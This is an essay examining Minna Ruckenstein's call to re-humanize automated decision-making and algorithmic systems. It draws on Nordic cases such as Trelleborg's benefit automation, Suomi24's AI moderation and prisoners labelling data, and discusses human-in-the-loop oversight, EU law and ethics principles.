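# Minna Ruckenstein's call to re-humanize automated decision-making and algorithmic systems

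## What Ruckenstein means by re-humanizing algorithmic systems

Minna Ruckenstein is professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at the University of Helsinki, where she directs the Datafied Life Collaboratory, a research group that studies the emotional, social, political and economic sides of data and algorithms. She takes an anthropological approach, studying software through the people who build it, sell it, supply its data and live with the results. *Minna Ruckenstein*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, also lists media research and consumer economics among the fields she draws on.

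Ruckenstein uses "re-humanizing" to mean making visible, and then strengthening, the part people play in algorithmic systems. A research network that Martin Berg coordinated at Malmö University also had the word in its name from 2019 to 2023. The network's project page, *Re-humanising Automated Decision-Making*, already contains the core of the idea, which is that people take part in every stage of automated decisions but the usual picture of automation leaves them out. Ruckenstein worked on the idea with Nordic colleagues at a workshop in 2020 and put it most briefly in a two-page column in 2022.

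### Two terms and a benefits office

*Re-humanising automated decision-making* (Ruckenstein, Lomborg and Hansen, 2020), the report of that workshop, defines automated decision-making (ADM) as delegating decisions to a public body or company that applies human-made decision models automatically. The wording closely resembles the definition in *Automating Society 2019* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019), a survey by a non-profit that monitors such systems, but adds "human-made". Anyone who accepts the new definition therefore accepts that people are involved somewhere in the procedure.

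An algorithmic system is software that sorts, ranks, predicts or decides, together with the people, data and organisations that keep it working.

At the workshop, Anne Kaun of Södertörn University presented the case of Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 46,000 residents that has automated decisions on social benefits since 2017. Officials process every first application by hand, but recipients must reapply each month, and a simple decision tree handles these follow-ups by checking the applicant's details against databases such as the tax agency's. The number of caseworkers on benefit applications fell from eleven to three. Handing the monthly decision to the tree is ADM. The algorithmic system also includes the databases, the three remaining caseworkers, whoever wrote the decision tree, and the applicants.

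### The argument of the column

*Time to re-humanize algorithmic systems* (Ruckenstein, 2022) is a short opinion column in the journal *AI & Society*, published online in May 2022 and in print in 2023. Ruckenstein calls for a research agenda and presents no new data. She begins by arguing that algorithms are now used in credit scoring, hiring, benefits, diagnosis and the grading of students, yet few researchers study how people imagine these systems, live with them or promote them. In her view, the research community focuses instead on the "algorithmic drama".

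The phrase comes from Malte Ziewitz, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University. *Governing Algorithms* (Ziewitz, 2016) describes a drama in two acts. In the first, writers introduce algorithms as powerful actors in many domains, making them the subjects of sentences in which they "adjudicate" or "make mistakes". In the second, it turns out that nobody can see how algorithms do these things. This reinforces the drama, because readers take the obscurity as another sign of power. Ziewitz himself was concerned with the category of "the algorithm". When historians and ethnographers look at it closely, they find a mix of organisations, data, habits and code, and he wanted scholars to watch how people invoke the term in particular situations. Ruckenstein adds that the drama also crowds out ordinary experience.

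Ruckenstein finds optimistic and pessimistic versions of the drama. In the optimistic one, machines beat people at Go, diagnose rare diseases and make homes and cities convenient. In the pessimistic one, algorithms capture whole societies and leave no free will, and critics treat the loss as a crisis that has already happened, without asking whether it has, how, or in which situations. Optimists and pessimists don't notice that they both treat the technology as an outside force to which people can only respond.

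People have to bring the force about, though, and Ruckenstein turns to their work, which both stories hide. Engineers, designers and marketers work to make a promised future look likely. Data workers gather, clean and label the material from which machines learn. Users spend uncounted hours adapting products to their own circumstances. Ruckenstein reasons that a future that takes this much work to maintain is not settled, and that researchers who follow the people doing this work will find other futures that the drama hides.

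The last step is weaker than the ones before it, because people who make a future every day may not be able to make a different one. Someone paid to label images, for example, contributes to the system but has almost no say in it. Following such workers may reveal alternatives or explain why there are none, so the column is best read as a reason to do that research.

### Tsing's mushroom, four roles and the word "AI"

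Ruckenstein opens the column with the anthropologist Anna Tsing, whose idea of friction between general technologies and particular places she borrows elsewhere. In *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015), Tsing asks for stories that remove the human from the leading role, the opposite of what Ruckenstein wants. Tsing follows the matsutake mushroom from site to site, which lets her see ecological and economic arrangements that a story about people would have missed. Ruckenstein adapts this technique by putting people at the centre. Stories about artificial intelligence already give the leading role to something non-human, so the human point of view is the unfamiliar one in this field, and adopting it can reveal as much as Tsing's focus on the mushroom.

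Ruckenstein writes that her research programme treats the people in her stories as promoters, innovators, accomplices and skeptics of a world that algorithms help to shape. She does not define these roles, but calling people "accomplices" rules out a story of good humans against bad machines. All four roles are active, and none quite fits the Trelleborg applicant whose details the decision tree checks against the tax register. That applicant does not promote the system and has little opportunity to be skeptical of it.

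In the column, she consistently avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a mechanical power that runs without people. The 2020 report gives the same reason for preferring ADM. In *Who is GenAI?*, a later post about generative AI (systems that produce text and images), Ruckenstein uses the term "artificial intelligence" freely and speaks of people accepting AI as a teammate. She still holds that the technology depends on people, arguing that generative AI will do well because they adjust their work to it, feed it cultural cues and do unseen labour for it. But she now describes people and machines as shaping each other as they develop, which gives the machine a larger part than the column did. She also allows that this process may be eroding people's autonomy, a worry that in 2022 she associated with the pessimists.

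### From what ADM is to what it does

The 2020 workshop applied the approach to eight cases from Finland, Sweden and Denmark, most of them in health and welfare. Its participants found that lawyers, designers, data scientists and ethnographers mean different things by ADM. Ruckenstein and colleagues address this with questions rather than a shared classification. They propose examining the technical set-up carefully, then putting it aside to ask what the system does, to whom, and which problem its owners expect it to solve.

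The Trelleborg case shows why that helps. The parties there dispute whether the municipality has automated its decisions. Its project manager maintains that a civil servant always makes the final judgement on whether a person is fit for the job market. The municipality prefers the term "decision support", mainly, in Kaun's account, because the law did not yet allow fully automated municipal decisions. Researchers who had to classify the system would have to take a side, but if they ask what it does, they can study the dispute itself and the loss of eight caseworker posts.

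Tuukka Lehtiniemi gives a clearer example. Eksote, a health and social care district in south-eastern Finland with about 130,000 residents, wanted software that would warn professionals when a client showed signs of future trouble. Professionals defined the bad outcomes, such as substance abuse or a child being taken into custody, and a machine-learning model searched the records for what preceded them. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, recount that it found 1,340 risk factors for children and young people, from bad teeth to parents' missed appointments at the maternity clinic. Lehtiniemi argues that whether a warning on a social worker's screen is an automated decision depends on the office. Staff may ignore the warnings as untrustworthy, or they may come to feel that they cannot ignore them, for fear of how the choice would look afterwards, and the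 code does not determine which. In the second case, the software effectively decides where help goes.

Many of the report's systems were still unfinished in 2020, so its cases often record what ADM was supposed to do, a difficulty the report partly admits. Finnish law at the time allowed Eksote's model to be used for research on data that identified nobody, but not for continuous warnings about named individuals. In that case, the question "what does it do?" could not yet be answered except with the hopes and fears Lehtiniemi warned against.

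The report also stresses that people are "implicated" in these systems, meaning that they have helped to produce an outcome or had to change because of it, and are not just present. The Finnish Immigration Service's chatbot, which Sonal Makhija presented, shows how little it can take to implicate someone. The bot picks out keywords and can handle only short sentences, so customers shorten their messages until it can process them, and agency staff may have to review their questions to extend its answers. Makhija asks whether a tool meant to spare people routine work leaves them doing more mechanical work.

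However, Ruckenstein and colleagues use "implicated" broadly, both for people who design a service and for those who appear in it only as objects of data collection. They add that people are "intentionally involved", which describes the designer far better than the child whose dental record became a risk factor. Anyone who wants to assign responsibility will need finer distinctions than "implicated" provides.

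### A description, a method and a norm

"Re-humanizing" combines three claims that need separate support: a descriptive claim that people are already present throughout algorithmic systems, a methodological claim that researchers should study these systems by following those people, and a normative claim that machines should not work autonomously. Ruckenstein merges the descriptive and normative claims in one phrase of the column, when she challenges the notion that machines "could or should ever work autonomously".

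The description is well supported. Ruckenstein and her three co-editors repeat it in the introduction to *Everyday Automation* (Pink, Berg and colleagues, 2022), where they argue that AI and ADM "do not and cannot exist" independently of human thought and action. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver gives an example from a music recommendation company he calls Whisper. An engineer, Brad, changes how much weight the software gives to popularity or tempo, then listens to the resulting station. If he likes it, a teammate listens, then the whole team and its product manager, then the company, then small groups of users. If users listen less, the manager reverses the change. Seaver advises anyone who cannot find a human in the loop to look for "a bigger loop".

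This is good advice for fieldwork, but it makes the description nearly impossible to refute, because a large enough loop includes people behind any machine. The description therefore tells us little about how much any person had to do with a particular decision, which is what the norm concerns. The description and the norm use "autonomous" differently. In the description, an autonomous machine is one that owes nothing to people. No such machine exists, so a norm against them would forbid the impossible. To have any content, the norm must concern machines that complete a decision without a person taking part in it. Those do exist, and Trelleborg's decision tree handles monthly applications in roughly this way. People wrote the tree, but whether a caseworker should also read each form depends on other things, such as how often the tree is wrong and how easily applicants can get mistakes corrected.

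One of the workshop's own cases runs against the norm. Henriette Langstrup of the University of Copenhagen described people with type 1 diabetes who build their own automated insulin systems. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how much insulin the body needs, and a pump delivers it. By the estimate she gave in 2020, at least 2,000 people were doing this, without regulatory approval and sometimes against medical advice. The users are closely involved, assembling the device, tuning it and helping one another online, but they want the machine to take over decisions that wear them out. Langstrup calls this a way to re-humanize diabetes technology, though she notes that most users still enter their meals by hand, that the device brings new decisions, and that some feel "algorithmic vertigo" at trusting code they do not fully understand. She starts from the same description as Ruckenstein's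 column, but in her case people end up delegating more to the machine.

Seaver agrees that people are part of algorithmic systems but rejects, on principle, the norm that they should be. He warns anthropologists against what he calls the analog slot, the habit of defending whatever computers supposedly lack, such as feeling, context or serendipity. This habit defines humans by contrast with computers. He adds that being the human inside the machine is neither pleasant nor empowering for many underpaid moderators and data workers, so their presence is no argument for keeping them there. Ruckenstein comes close to the analog slot when she writes that machines "cannot feel or make sense of life". She relies on that claim to get from the fact that people are part of these systems to the conclusion that they should be, so it needs testing for each task and again as machines improve.

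She states the norm more mildly in the abstract of *How to make the most of machines?*, an Aalto University talk. There she says that algorithmic systems should ideally combine the strengths of machines and humans, and that people must first learn what those strengths are in particular situations. This version is easier to defend, and fieldwork can help identify those strengths. By 2020, the Finnish Immigration Service had drawn up a similar division of labour. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi report that it planned to fully automate only straightforward decisions in the applicant's favour, not refusals or cases that call for individual consideration. The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee still criticised the accompanying bill, citing good governance and officials' responsibility for the legality of their actions. Those objections would apply no matter how many people had helped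 to build the software.

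## Ruckenstein's case against the "human in the loop"

A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or corrects what a machine produces. *Humans, Machines and Decision Responsibility*, a University of Melbourne project page, describes calls to "re-humanise" automated decisions in the hope that human control will defend human values. Regulators often act on this hope by requiring a human in the loop. Ruckenstein means something else by "re-humanize", and her work contains an argument that such a requirement achieves less than its supporters expect.

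Ruckenstein says little about the human in the loop by name, so a reader has to piece her argument together. Neither her 2022 column nor the 2020 workshop report uses the phrase. The workshop's programme, ADM Nordic's *ADM Network Meeting*, lists a talk on humans in the loop, but Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University gave it. His talk was about recommendations by the European Union's expert group on AI, and the written report does not include it.

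### "Human-centric" loops

Ruckenstein comes closest to discussing the "human in the loop" in her column's passage about MyData, a Finnish initiative whose activists and developers want individuals to control the data that others hold about them. The developers aim for "human-centric" data arrangements, but she observes that in practice this often means tying people efficiently into "human–technology loops". Developers who set out to re-humanize technology then tend to dehumanize it, because they expect people to fit prescribed machine processes. The passage is about data management, not people who check automated decisions, and she gives no example.

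AuroraAI, a programme led by Finland's Ministry of Finance, is an example. The ministry presented it as a concept for a "human-centric and ethical society". As Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi describe the plan, software would combine data from many public agencies, recognise "life events" such as retirement or losing a job, and suggest services to the person concerned. The citizen at the centre of this loop could accept or decline the suggestions but would have no say in how the system worked, because other people would already have decided what counts as a life event, which services to offer, and whether to maximise service use, cut costs or improve well-being. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi ask on what legal or moral grounds anyone would make those choices, and note that offering divorce services to a couple as soon as they met the statistical criteria would probably offend people.

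People make judgements at every stage of an automated system, including when they choose the problem, label the data and set thresholds. Talk of a "human in the loop" instead starts with a machine that decides and then adds a person to correct it. A reviewer who only checks outputs does not examine the earlier judgements, so a rule that requires only this check leaves most of them ungoverned. Ruckenstein states outright that people are involved at every stage. Her objection to putting the machine first is implicit in the MyData passage and in her dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". The conclusion about late reviewers is an inference from her work.

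Other researchers have independently reached parts of the argument. In *Intraversionen von Mensch KI Relationen*, Vepřek (2025) draws on several years of ethnography among people who build and use "human computation" systems, which combine human and machine work on a task. She concludes that the human-in-the-loop approach misses how relations between people and machines change in everyday use. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024), which takes up the call to "rehumanise automation", attributes part of the enthusiasm for smart devices to unacknowledged workers who fill the gaps between machines and users. If these workers remain unacknowledged, a rule about the visible reviewer will not cover them.

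But Melanie Fink points out, in a conversation summarised by Leiden University (2026), that "human in the loop" may refer to an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant reviewing individual outputs, or someone who can press stop. Anyone who uses the phrase that broadly already accepts Ruckenstein's description. Her argument works against the narrow meaning, in which one person at the end is supposed to answer for the whole system.

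### How moderators' decisions became a model

Suomi24, one of Finland's largest online forums, has used an AI moderator since 2017. In 2020 the forum reported about 31,000 new threads and 315,000 comments a month. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi describe how the supplier, Utopia Analytics, trained a machine-learning model on the forum's records of what human moderators had removed. The forum sends new posts to the model, which accepts or rejects them. If a post is borderline, or unlike anything in the earlier data, the model can pass it to a human moderator, whose decision becomes new training material. The model's sensitivity is adjustable.

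In *Will AI be able to moderate online discussions like humans?* (2017), the supplier, Utopia Analytics, says that slang and spelling mistakes no longer confuse the best products, but adds that AI "cannot fully replace human intelligence".

Earlier moderators' decisions affect every post, including the thousands that no moderator sees, though an ordinary account of the loop would mention only the moderators who receive the borderline posts. If moderators had been too harsh on some subject for years, the model would learn to judge it just as harshly, and with confidence. Few of those posts would be sent to a reviewer as borderline, so the reviewer would have little chance of noticing. Whoever sets the model's sensitivity also makes a decision about all the posts at once.

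Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi go further and write that the model "only mirrors decisions human moderators have already made". This overstates the human role. A moderator who removed an insult in 2015 did not decide on a differently worded post in 2020. The model extends the old decisions to the new post, which nobody has judged, and it can do so in ways the moderator would have rejected.

Soon after the launch, users noticed that messages were disappearing at random. Some suspected an attack on free speech. Others noticed that the missing messages had features in common, such as links, and blamed a faulty AI. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi think bugs in the forum's own technical system are the more likely cause. The Suomi24 team restored wrongly removed messages and explained publicly how it divided the work between people and the machine.

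If they are right about the bugs, the moderators checking borderline posts were badly placed to find the fault, because they received the posts the model was unsure about and the fault lay outside the model. Users noticed the fault but were wrong about its cause. To catch such failures, a forum needs a way for users to complain and staff who can trace a removal through all of the forum's software, and a rule requiring human review of the model's outputs provides neither.

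### The moderators' view, and the logic of care

For *Re-humanizing the platform*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, Ruckenstein and her Helsinki colleague Linda Turunen interviewed professional moderators in Finland. *Unohda median murros* (Ruckenstein, Turunen and colleagues, 2020), the project's final report, describes how the team then tested its findings at a workshop in April 2018. The 13 participants had all moderated or worked with moderation, at media houses in the Helsinki region or at companies that sell the service. The team also followed two AI tools in use: the Utopia model at Aller Media, which then owned Suomi24, and one that the software company Vincit had built for Yle, Finland's public broadcaster.

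The project found moderators caught between the platform's business model and the needs of the wider discussion. A machine that works well frees them for other tasks, but one that works badly makes people resemble algorithms and may leave moderators clicking through whatever it could not sort, at its pace and in its categories. This complaint is more specific than the general one that automation pushes people out, because the moderator stays in the loop. In the column, Ruckenstein describes the research as a study of how moderators would like to divide the work. Moderators have an obvious interest in concluding that good moderation needs skilled moderators, so their testimony is better evidence about the quality of their jobs than about the accuracy of the software.

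Five months after Yle launched its tool, Yle journalist Björksten (2018) wrote in *Try to inject hate speech, AI will weed it out* that automatic moderation had already improved the discussions. In January 2020 Yle announced that it was giving up the tool, and wrote in the headline that only the human eye could make out the tones of a discussion. Yle's decision is evidence against that tool but not against the language models that have appeared since.

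Ruckenstein and Turunen interpret moderation through the "logic of care", a term from the anthropologist and philosopher Annemarie Mol. In this logic, people keep adjusting a treatment or technology to one another's needs, and the work has no natural end. Mol contrasts it with a "logic of choice", in which a service offers options and the transaction is complete once an individual consents to one.

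In the workshop report by Ruckenstein and colleagues, Sonja Trifuljesko of the University of Helsinki applied the contrast between the logic of choice and the logic of care to Omaolo, a Finnish set of online symptom checkers. People used its coronavirus checker more than a million times between March and August 2020. The checker asked for consent and allowed anonymous use, so it raised few problems under the logic of choice, and Trifuljesko found no public criticism of it on ethical grounds. But it worked only in Finnish, Swedish and English, while Somali speakers in Helsinki had a much higher infection rate than other groups, at least early in the pandemic. Under the logic of care, the lack of a checker they could easily use was a failure, even though nobody had forced them to use the existing one.

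Approving or rejecting an output resembles the logic of choice, because the reviewer makes a single decision and then closes the case. A moderator working by the logic of care would follow the conversation, see how a removal affected it, and change the rules if they fitted badly. Co-liberative Computing, an unsigned online summary of Ruckenstein's book *The Feel of Algorithms*, reports that the book extends the idea to algorithms in general, asking for shared responsibility and for systems that people can correct. However, sharing responsibility makes it harder for someone whose benefit has stopped to know which person must fix it.

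### Trelleborg and the insulin loopers

Trelleborg's benefit system shows how useful a human in the loop can be to an organisation. The municipality can call the decision tree "decision support" and stay in a legal grey area by pointing to its civil servants. Anne Kaun reports that critics still questioned the system's legality and transparency and the future of the civil servants. Having a person at the last step did not settle these questions, which fits Ruckenstein's argument.

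But Trelleborg municipality could also use her description to defend its own system. If people are present throughout every algorithmic system, the municipality can truthfully say they are present in this one, and that will reassure readers who ought to ask more questions. For an applicant, it matters whether one of the three remaining caseworkers has the time and authority to depart from the decision tree's result.

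Trelleborg's results are hard to attribute to either the people or the automated system. About 450 residents stopped relying on benefits in 2017, the year the system began, compared with about 168 five years earlier. The municipality and journalists credited a wider programme for getting long-term unemployed people into work, as well as automation. People can also leave benefits without having received a correct decision, so the figure doesn't show whether the decision tree or its reviewers made good decisions.

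The home-built insulin systems that Henriette Langstrup presented are a harder case for Ruckenstein. Their users call themselves "loopers" because they use an algorithm to close the loop between sensor, pump and body, which for them means taking the human out of it. Someone with type 1 diabetes normally has to keep calculating doses from food, activity and glucose readings, following instructions from remote health professionals. Ordinary treatment therefore already has a human in the loop, and the work exhausts that person. Dana Lewis, one of the first to build such a system, wrote that a computer would monitor constantly and respond faster than a person in most situations. After closing the loop, she never wanted to turn the system off.

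Ruckenstein can reply that the loopers, who build and tune their own devices, control the early stages that a late reviewer would never reach. This supports her claim about where human judgement matters, but not her view that machines should never work autonomously. Applicants in Trelleborg cannot adjust the decision tree the way loopers adjust their devices. Langstrup also calls the loopers a highly elitist group and notes that people affected by other automated systems may not even know about the automation.

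Like Ruckenstein, *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) holds that all AI involves human thinking, but it sorts technologies by whether they enhance that thinking, displace it harmfully, or replace it without enhancing or harming it. The loopers would presumably say that their pump replaces a tiresome calculation and leaves them freer to think about other things, an effect that counting the people present would not reveal.

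### Why the law wants a reviewer

European law gives a strong reason to keep a person at the point of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a person consents, but the organisation must then let that person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the start date for systems used in areas such as public benefits, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

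Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi describe two Finnish cases that show what people lose without such rules. Kela, the social insurance institution, had issued tens of thousands of automated unemployment benefit decisions with no contact person who could explain them. In 2019 the Chancellor of Justice, who oversees whether authorities act lawfully, opened an investigation. The Tax Administration fully automated more than 80% of its tax decisions and said that a ban on this would force it to hire over 2,000 people. It did name an official as "process owner" for each automated process. The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsperson, Maija Sakslin, found this too indirect because it left unclear who was accountable for a decision, and she declared the procedures unlawful.

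The tax case supports both sides. Sakslin wanted a person who could be held to account, and a study of the many people who shaped the software cannot provide one. If anything, a long list of contributors makes it easier for each to blame the others. But the Tax Administration did have a named person for every process, and being named did not make that person responsible.

Lawmakers can also make matters worse by adding a person carelessly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see something an algorithm does badly, add a human who is supposed to do it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. In the Aalto University abstract, Ruckenstein also hopes to combine human and machine strengths. This comes close to the trap, but she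 mostly avoids it because she wants people to find out first what those strengths are.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

A late reviewer would still be useful if reviewers reliably caught mistakes. The best-known evidence that they sometimes do comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

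This is evidence against any claim that human reviewers make no difference. It also suggests that reviewers are useful when they have information the score does not use. The hotline staff had their own job to do and heard such details from the caller. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output and a button has much less to go on. The study covers one agency and an older kind of tool, so it shows that people can catch errors, but not how often they do elsewhere.

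Newer evidence from content moderation complicates the idea of an error. Barnoy (2026) compared how registered users, a platform's AI system and professional moderators judged the same real comments. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, the three applied different thresholds, which may make them more useful together than as substitutes. A second judge with a different threshold can notice what the first misses, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop. But when a moderator overrules the AI, the platform learns that they disagree and still has to decide whose threshold it wants. That decision belongs to the earlier stages that Ruckenstein draws attention to.

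Fink makes the most practical defence of oversight. She agrees that organisations often set reviewers up to fail by making civil servants formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence. She proposes defining the reviewer's role in advance. Oversight can aim to improve outputs, ensure a fair process or make someone accountable, and each aim needs a different person with different powers. Someone hired to improve outputs should know the subject and have access to information that the machine lacks. Someone who ensures a fair process might need no technical skill, but would need enough time to listen to the applicant.

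Ruckenstein could accept all of this, and her fieldwork could help define the roles, but accepting it would narrow her argument. She would be left with the claim that a reviewer at the end of the process cannot make up for bad decisions about data, thresholds and aims. Organisations can act on that claim while keeping the reviewer.

### Agents that work alone

Ruckenstein developed these ideas around decision trees, risk scores and comment filters. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can take many of the steps without anyone's approval. People are still involved in building and training these agents, setting their tasks and dealing with the results, so her description remains true. But it has become less informative, because agents now do so much between one human decision and the next.

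Her definition of ADM, which refers to "human-made" decision models, also fits agents less well. People wrote every branch of Trelleborg's decision tree, so a critic could find most of the human judgement in it by reading it. But nobody wrote down the choices that an agent makes in the sixth hour of a task, and studying its designers and data workers will not reveal them all. Ruckenstein's argument relied on most of the judgement being human and happening early. With agents, more of it happens during the work. Governing the early stages is therefore no longer enough, and a final review is even less effective than before because the finished product may not show how the agent arrived at it. People also need to decide which actions require permission and have some way to monitor the work as it proceeds.

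The existence of capable agents cannot settle whether machines should work autonomously. The loopers suggest better tests. They let the pump act alone on a narrow task whose goal they set themselves, with a glucose reading to warn them when something goes wrong and the option of taking over. An agent repairing a copy of a program can meet similar conditions, but one that closed benefit cases overnight would not, because a family could miss the rent before anyone noticed the mistake.

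## Friction and everyday experience as an alternative to abstract ethics principles

Organisations that want to reassure people about automated systems often publish ethics principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Ruckenstein objects that this kind of ethics starts too far from the people concerned. A company can honestly say that its system respects every principle on its list without asking what the system changes for the people who live with it. Ruckenstein begins with those people and that question. In a chapter of the collection by Pink and colleagues, she and Tuukka Lehtiniemi argue that researchers need to find out what technologies promote in everyday life, by whom and for whom, and on what assumptions.

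Her book *The Feel of Algorithms* (2023) approaches the same questions through emotions, and its last main chapter is about care, which Mol defines as continual adjustment to people's needs. Feher (2024), in the review *Minna Ruckenstein, The Feel of Algorithms*, admires how the book pairs choice with care, and personal responsibility with the responsibility of those who plan technology. So Ruckenstein still values individual choice, the basis of most consent forms, but doesn't think it is enough for ethics.

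This differs from the better-known attack on principles. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless. A company can define "well-being" however it likes, engineers learn and work in places that mostly ignore ethics, and breaking a principle carries no penalty. Companies can use ethics statements to improve their reputations and put off regulation, which critics call "ethics washing". Munn cites an experiment in which software developers told to consider their profession's code of ethics showed no discernible difference from a control group.

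If a legislature fixed all this with precise wording, compulsory ethics training and heavy fines, Munn's criticisms would mostly no longer apply. Ruckenstein's would still apply, because the rules would cover only the harms their drafters had thought of. However, the developers' experiment would also be a fair test of her approach, since engineers who read users' stories might go on building exactly what they were building before.

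### Why a mistaken story can be evidence

Ruckenstein draws on about a decade of research, and her book focuses on interviews in which people tell stories about algorithms. One interviewee, a practical nurse she calls Maisa, wrote on Facebook that one of her children had broken an ankle. When a second child later broke an ankle, Maisa posted about that too. The same day, an insurance salesperson rang to offer extra accident cover, "because an ankle may break". Maisa wondered whether the company had been reading her posts.

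The insurer in Maisa's story probably hadn't used Facebook posts to personalise its marketing. Ruckenstein points out that the rules do not allow a Finnish insurer to do this, and that the story may not be strictly factual. She keeps the story because Maisa has no way to check it. Companies treat their most influential algorithms as trade secrets, and even marketing professionals have only partial information, so people fill the gap with anecdotes. In Kone Foundation's *Different routes algorithms cause outrage irritation and delight*, she explains that her subject is not "factual algorithms" but something people react to, which exists in the cultural imagination.

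Maisa's story is therefore good evidence that she feels watched and cannot find out whether she is right, but poor evidence about the insurer. A regulator who acted on it might investigate an innocent company, much as users of the Suomi24 forum noticed that posts were vanishing but blamed the wrong cause. UC Press' summary of *The Feel of Algorithms* describes feelings as an aid to recognising troubling practices. The evidence supports little more than that, so somebody still has to inspect the system to check whether a suspicion is correct.

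Ruckenstein looks for "structures of feeling" because one anecdote is limited evidence about a society. The phrase is the critic Raymond Williams's term for moods that people share before they have fully put them into words. Ruckenstein finds pleasure in convenience, fear of surveillance, and irritation at systems that misjudge people. These moods follow patterns because people face similar products, news stories and companies. In a 2025 review, summarised on Kris Yotam's wiki page *The Feel of Algorithms*, Taina Bucher adds that the book distinguishes passing emotional reactions from the intuitive "feel" for a system that people develop.

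Feher objects that Ruckenstein's interviewees are mainly professionals and experienced users, that too much of the book is about Facebook, and that its outlook is mostly dystopian. The objection about its outlook seems overstated, since the book has a chapter on convenience and optimism. The objection about the interviewees is serious, because Ruckenstein offers everyday experience as a corrective to expert ethics, and her educated interviewees are rather like the experts.

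### What counts as friction

Frank, another interviewee, works in digital marketing and would happily let Amazon's voice assistant learn his habits and reorder his detergent. Designers have long promised this sort of frictionless life, but Ruckenstein is interested in what gets in its way.

Ruckenstein uses "friction" to mean the resistance and mismatch that arise when a general technology meets particular people, places and values. An advertising system creates friction when it insults a woman by assuming from her age that she worries about wrinkles. A slow website is merely inconvenient, since a faster connection would solve the problem. Co-liberative Computing lists stereotyping, misclassification, commercial targeting and data extraction among the sources of irritation in the book's chapter on friction.

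Designers also use "friction" for delays they add on purpose, such as a bank's request to confirm a payment. Ruckenstein's friction comes from a mismatch that nobody planned, so researchers can learn something from it that the designers did not know.

She takes the idea from Anna Tsing's *Friction* (2005), in which friction also makes movement possible. A wheel needs the resistance of the road to move, and a global project likewise needs local people and conditions to advance. Friction can slow a technology, redirect it or help it spread. An irritated user may resist a system, but may also adapt to it and keep it going.

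### Finnish prisoners and a sales company

The fullest example concerns data labour. Vainu, a Helsinki start-up that sells business data to other companies' sales teams, needed people to label Finnish text to train its AI. When an article mentions "Nokia", for instance, someone has to mark whether that means the town, the company or the phone. For other labelling work, Vainu used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for tiny tasks, where it once offered $0.36 for labelling a business news article. It could not find enough Finnish speakers there, because social benefits in a Nordic welfare state make such low pay unattractive.

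This is friction in Tsing's sense, and it led Vainu to an unexpected source of labour, prisoners. Tuomas Rasila, one of the company's founders, took the idea to the Finnish prison service, and in March 2019 Vainu announced that prisoners were training its AI. Over 15 months, a few dozen prisoners in three closed wards in Helsinki and Turku highlighted names in different colours on specially adapted laptops. Closed prisons hold repeat offenders and people convicted of serious crimes. Vainu paid the prison service by the task, at ordinary click-work rates. The prisoners received €4.62 a day, the higher of two allowances set by law, and typically worked no more than a few hours.

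Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein found that Vainu wanted many workers on constant call, while prison officials wanted rehabilitation. The officials thought that reading and annotating text on a computer would prepare people for life outside better than packing screws, a job in which, one counsellor said, you can "check your brain at the door". They began with a women's ward in an otherwise male prison, and saw the work as suitable for prisoners who could not join group workshops. Staff told the researchers more than once about a woman who had never used a computer before and came to enjoy the news items she was labelling.

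For a while both sides got what they wanted. Vainu's staff were pleasantly surprised that the quality was higher than they had come to expect from Mechanical Turk. In the summer of 2020, new managers with no first-hand experience of the project decided that it was not core business and ended it. Prison officials tried to change their minds, even citing the researchers' study plans.

In her 2022 talk *Friction in data labour*, Ruckenstein argues that friction helps to uncover such contradictory aims. The chapter instead describes the project as "win–win" and attributes its end to companies' short-sightedness. But the aims may have been incompatible in the long run anyway. Lehtiniemi later told a reporter that prison labelling cannot expand much, because its purpose is rehabilitation, and that companies needing lots of Finnish data must look elsewhere. If Vainu had stayed, it would presumably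 have needed more labelled data than the prisons could provide.

### Is it exploitation?

Lilly Irani, who studies high-tech work, told *The Verge* in 2019 that hype about AI can disguise old forms of labour exploitation as prison reform. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein answer that the Finnish case differs from ordinary click work because prisoners choose among jobs, courses and rehabilitation programmes, and officials who know them consider whether the task will do them good. They add that exploitative or dehumanising qualities "become sidelined" when the goal is to improve marginal people's lives. This conclusion is hasty, because a good purpose may justify offering the work but doesn't raise the pay or show that the work helps.

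The evidence also lacks the prisoners' own accounts, a large gap for a research programme built on what people do and feel. The pandemic closed the prisons just as the researchers had obtained permission to go in, so they interviewed company representatives and prison officials. They acknowledge that the hopes they recorded were ones other people held on the prisoners' behalf.

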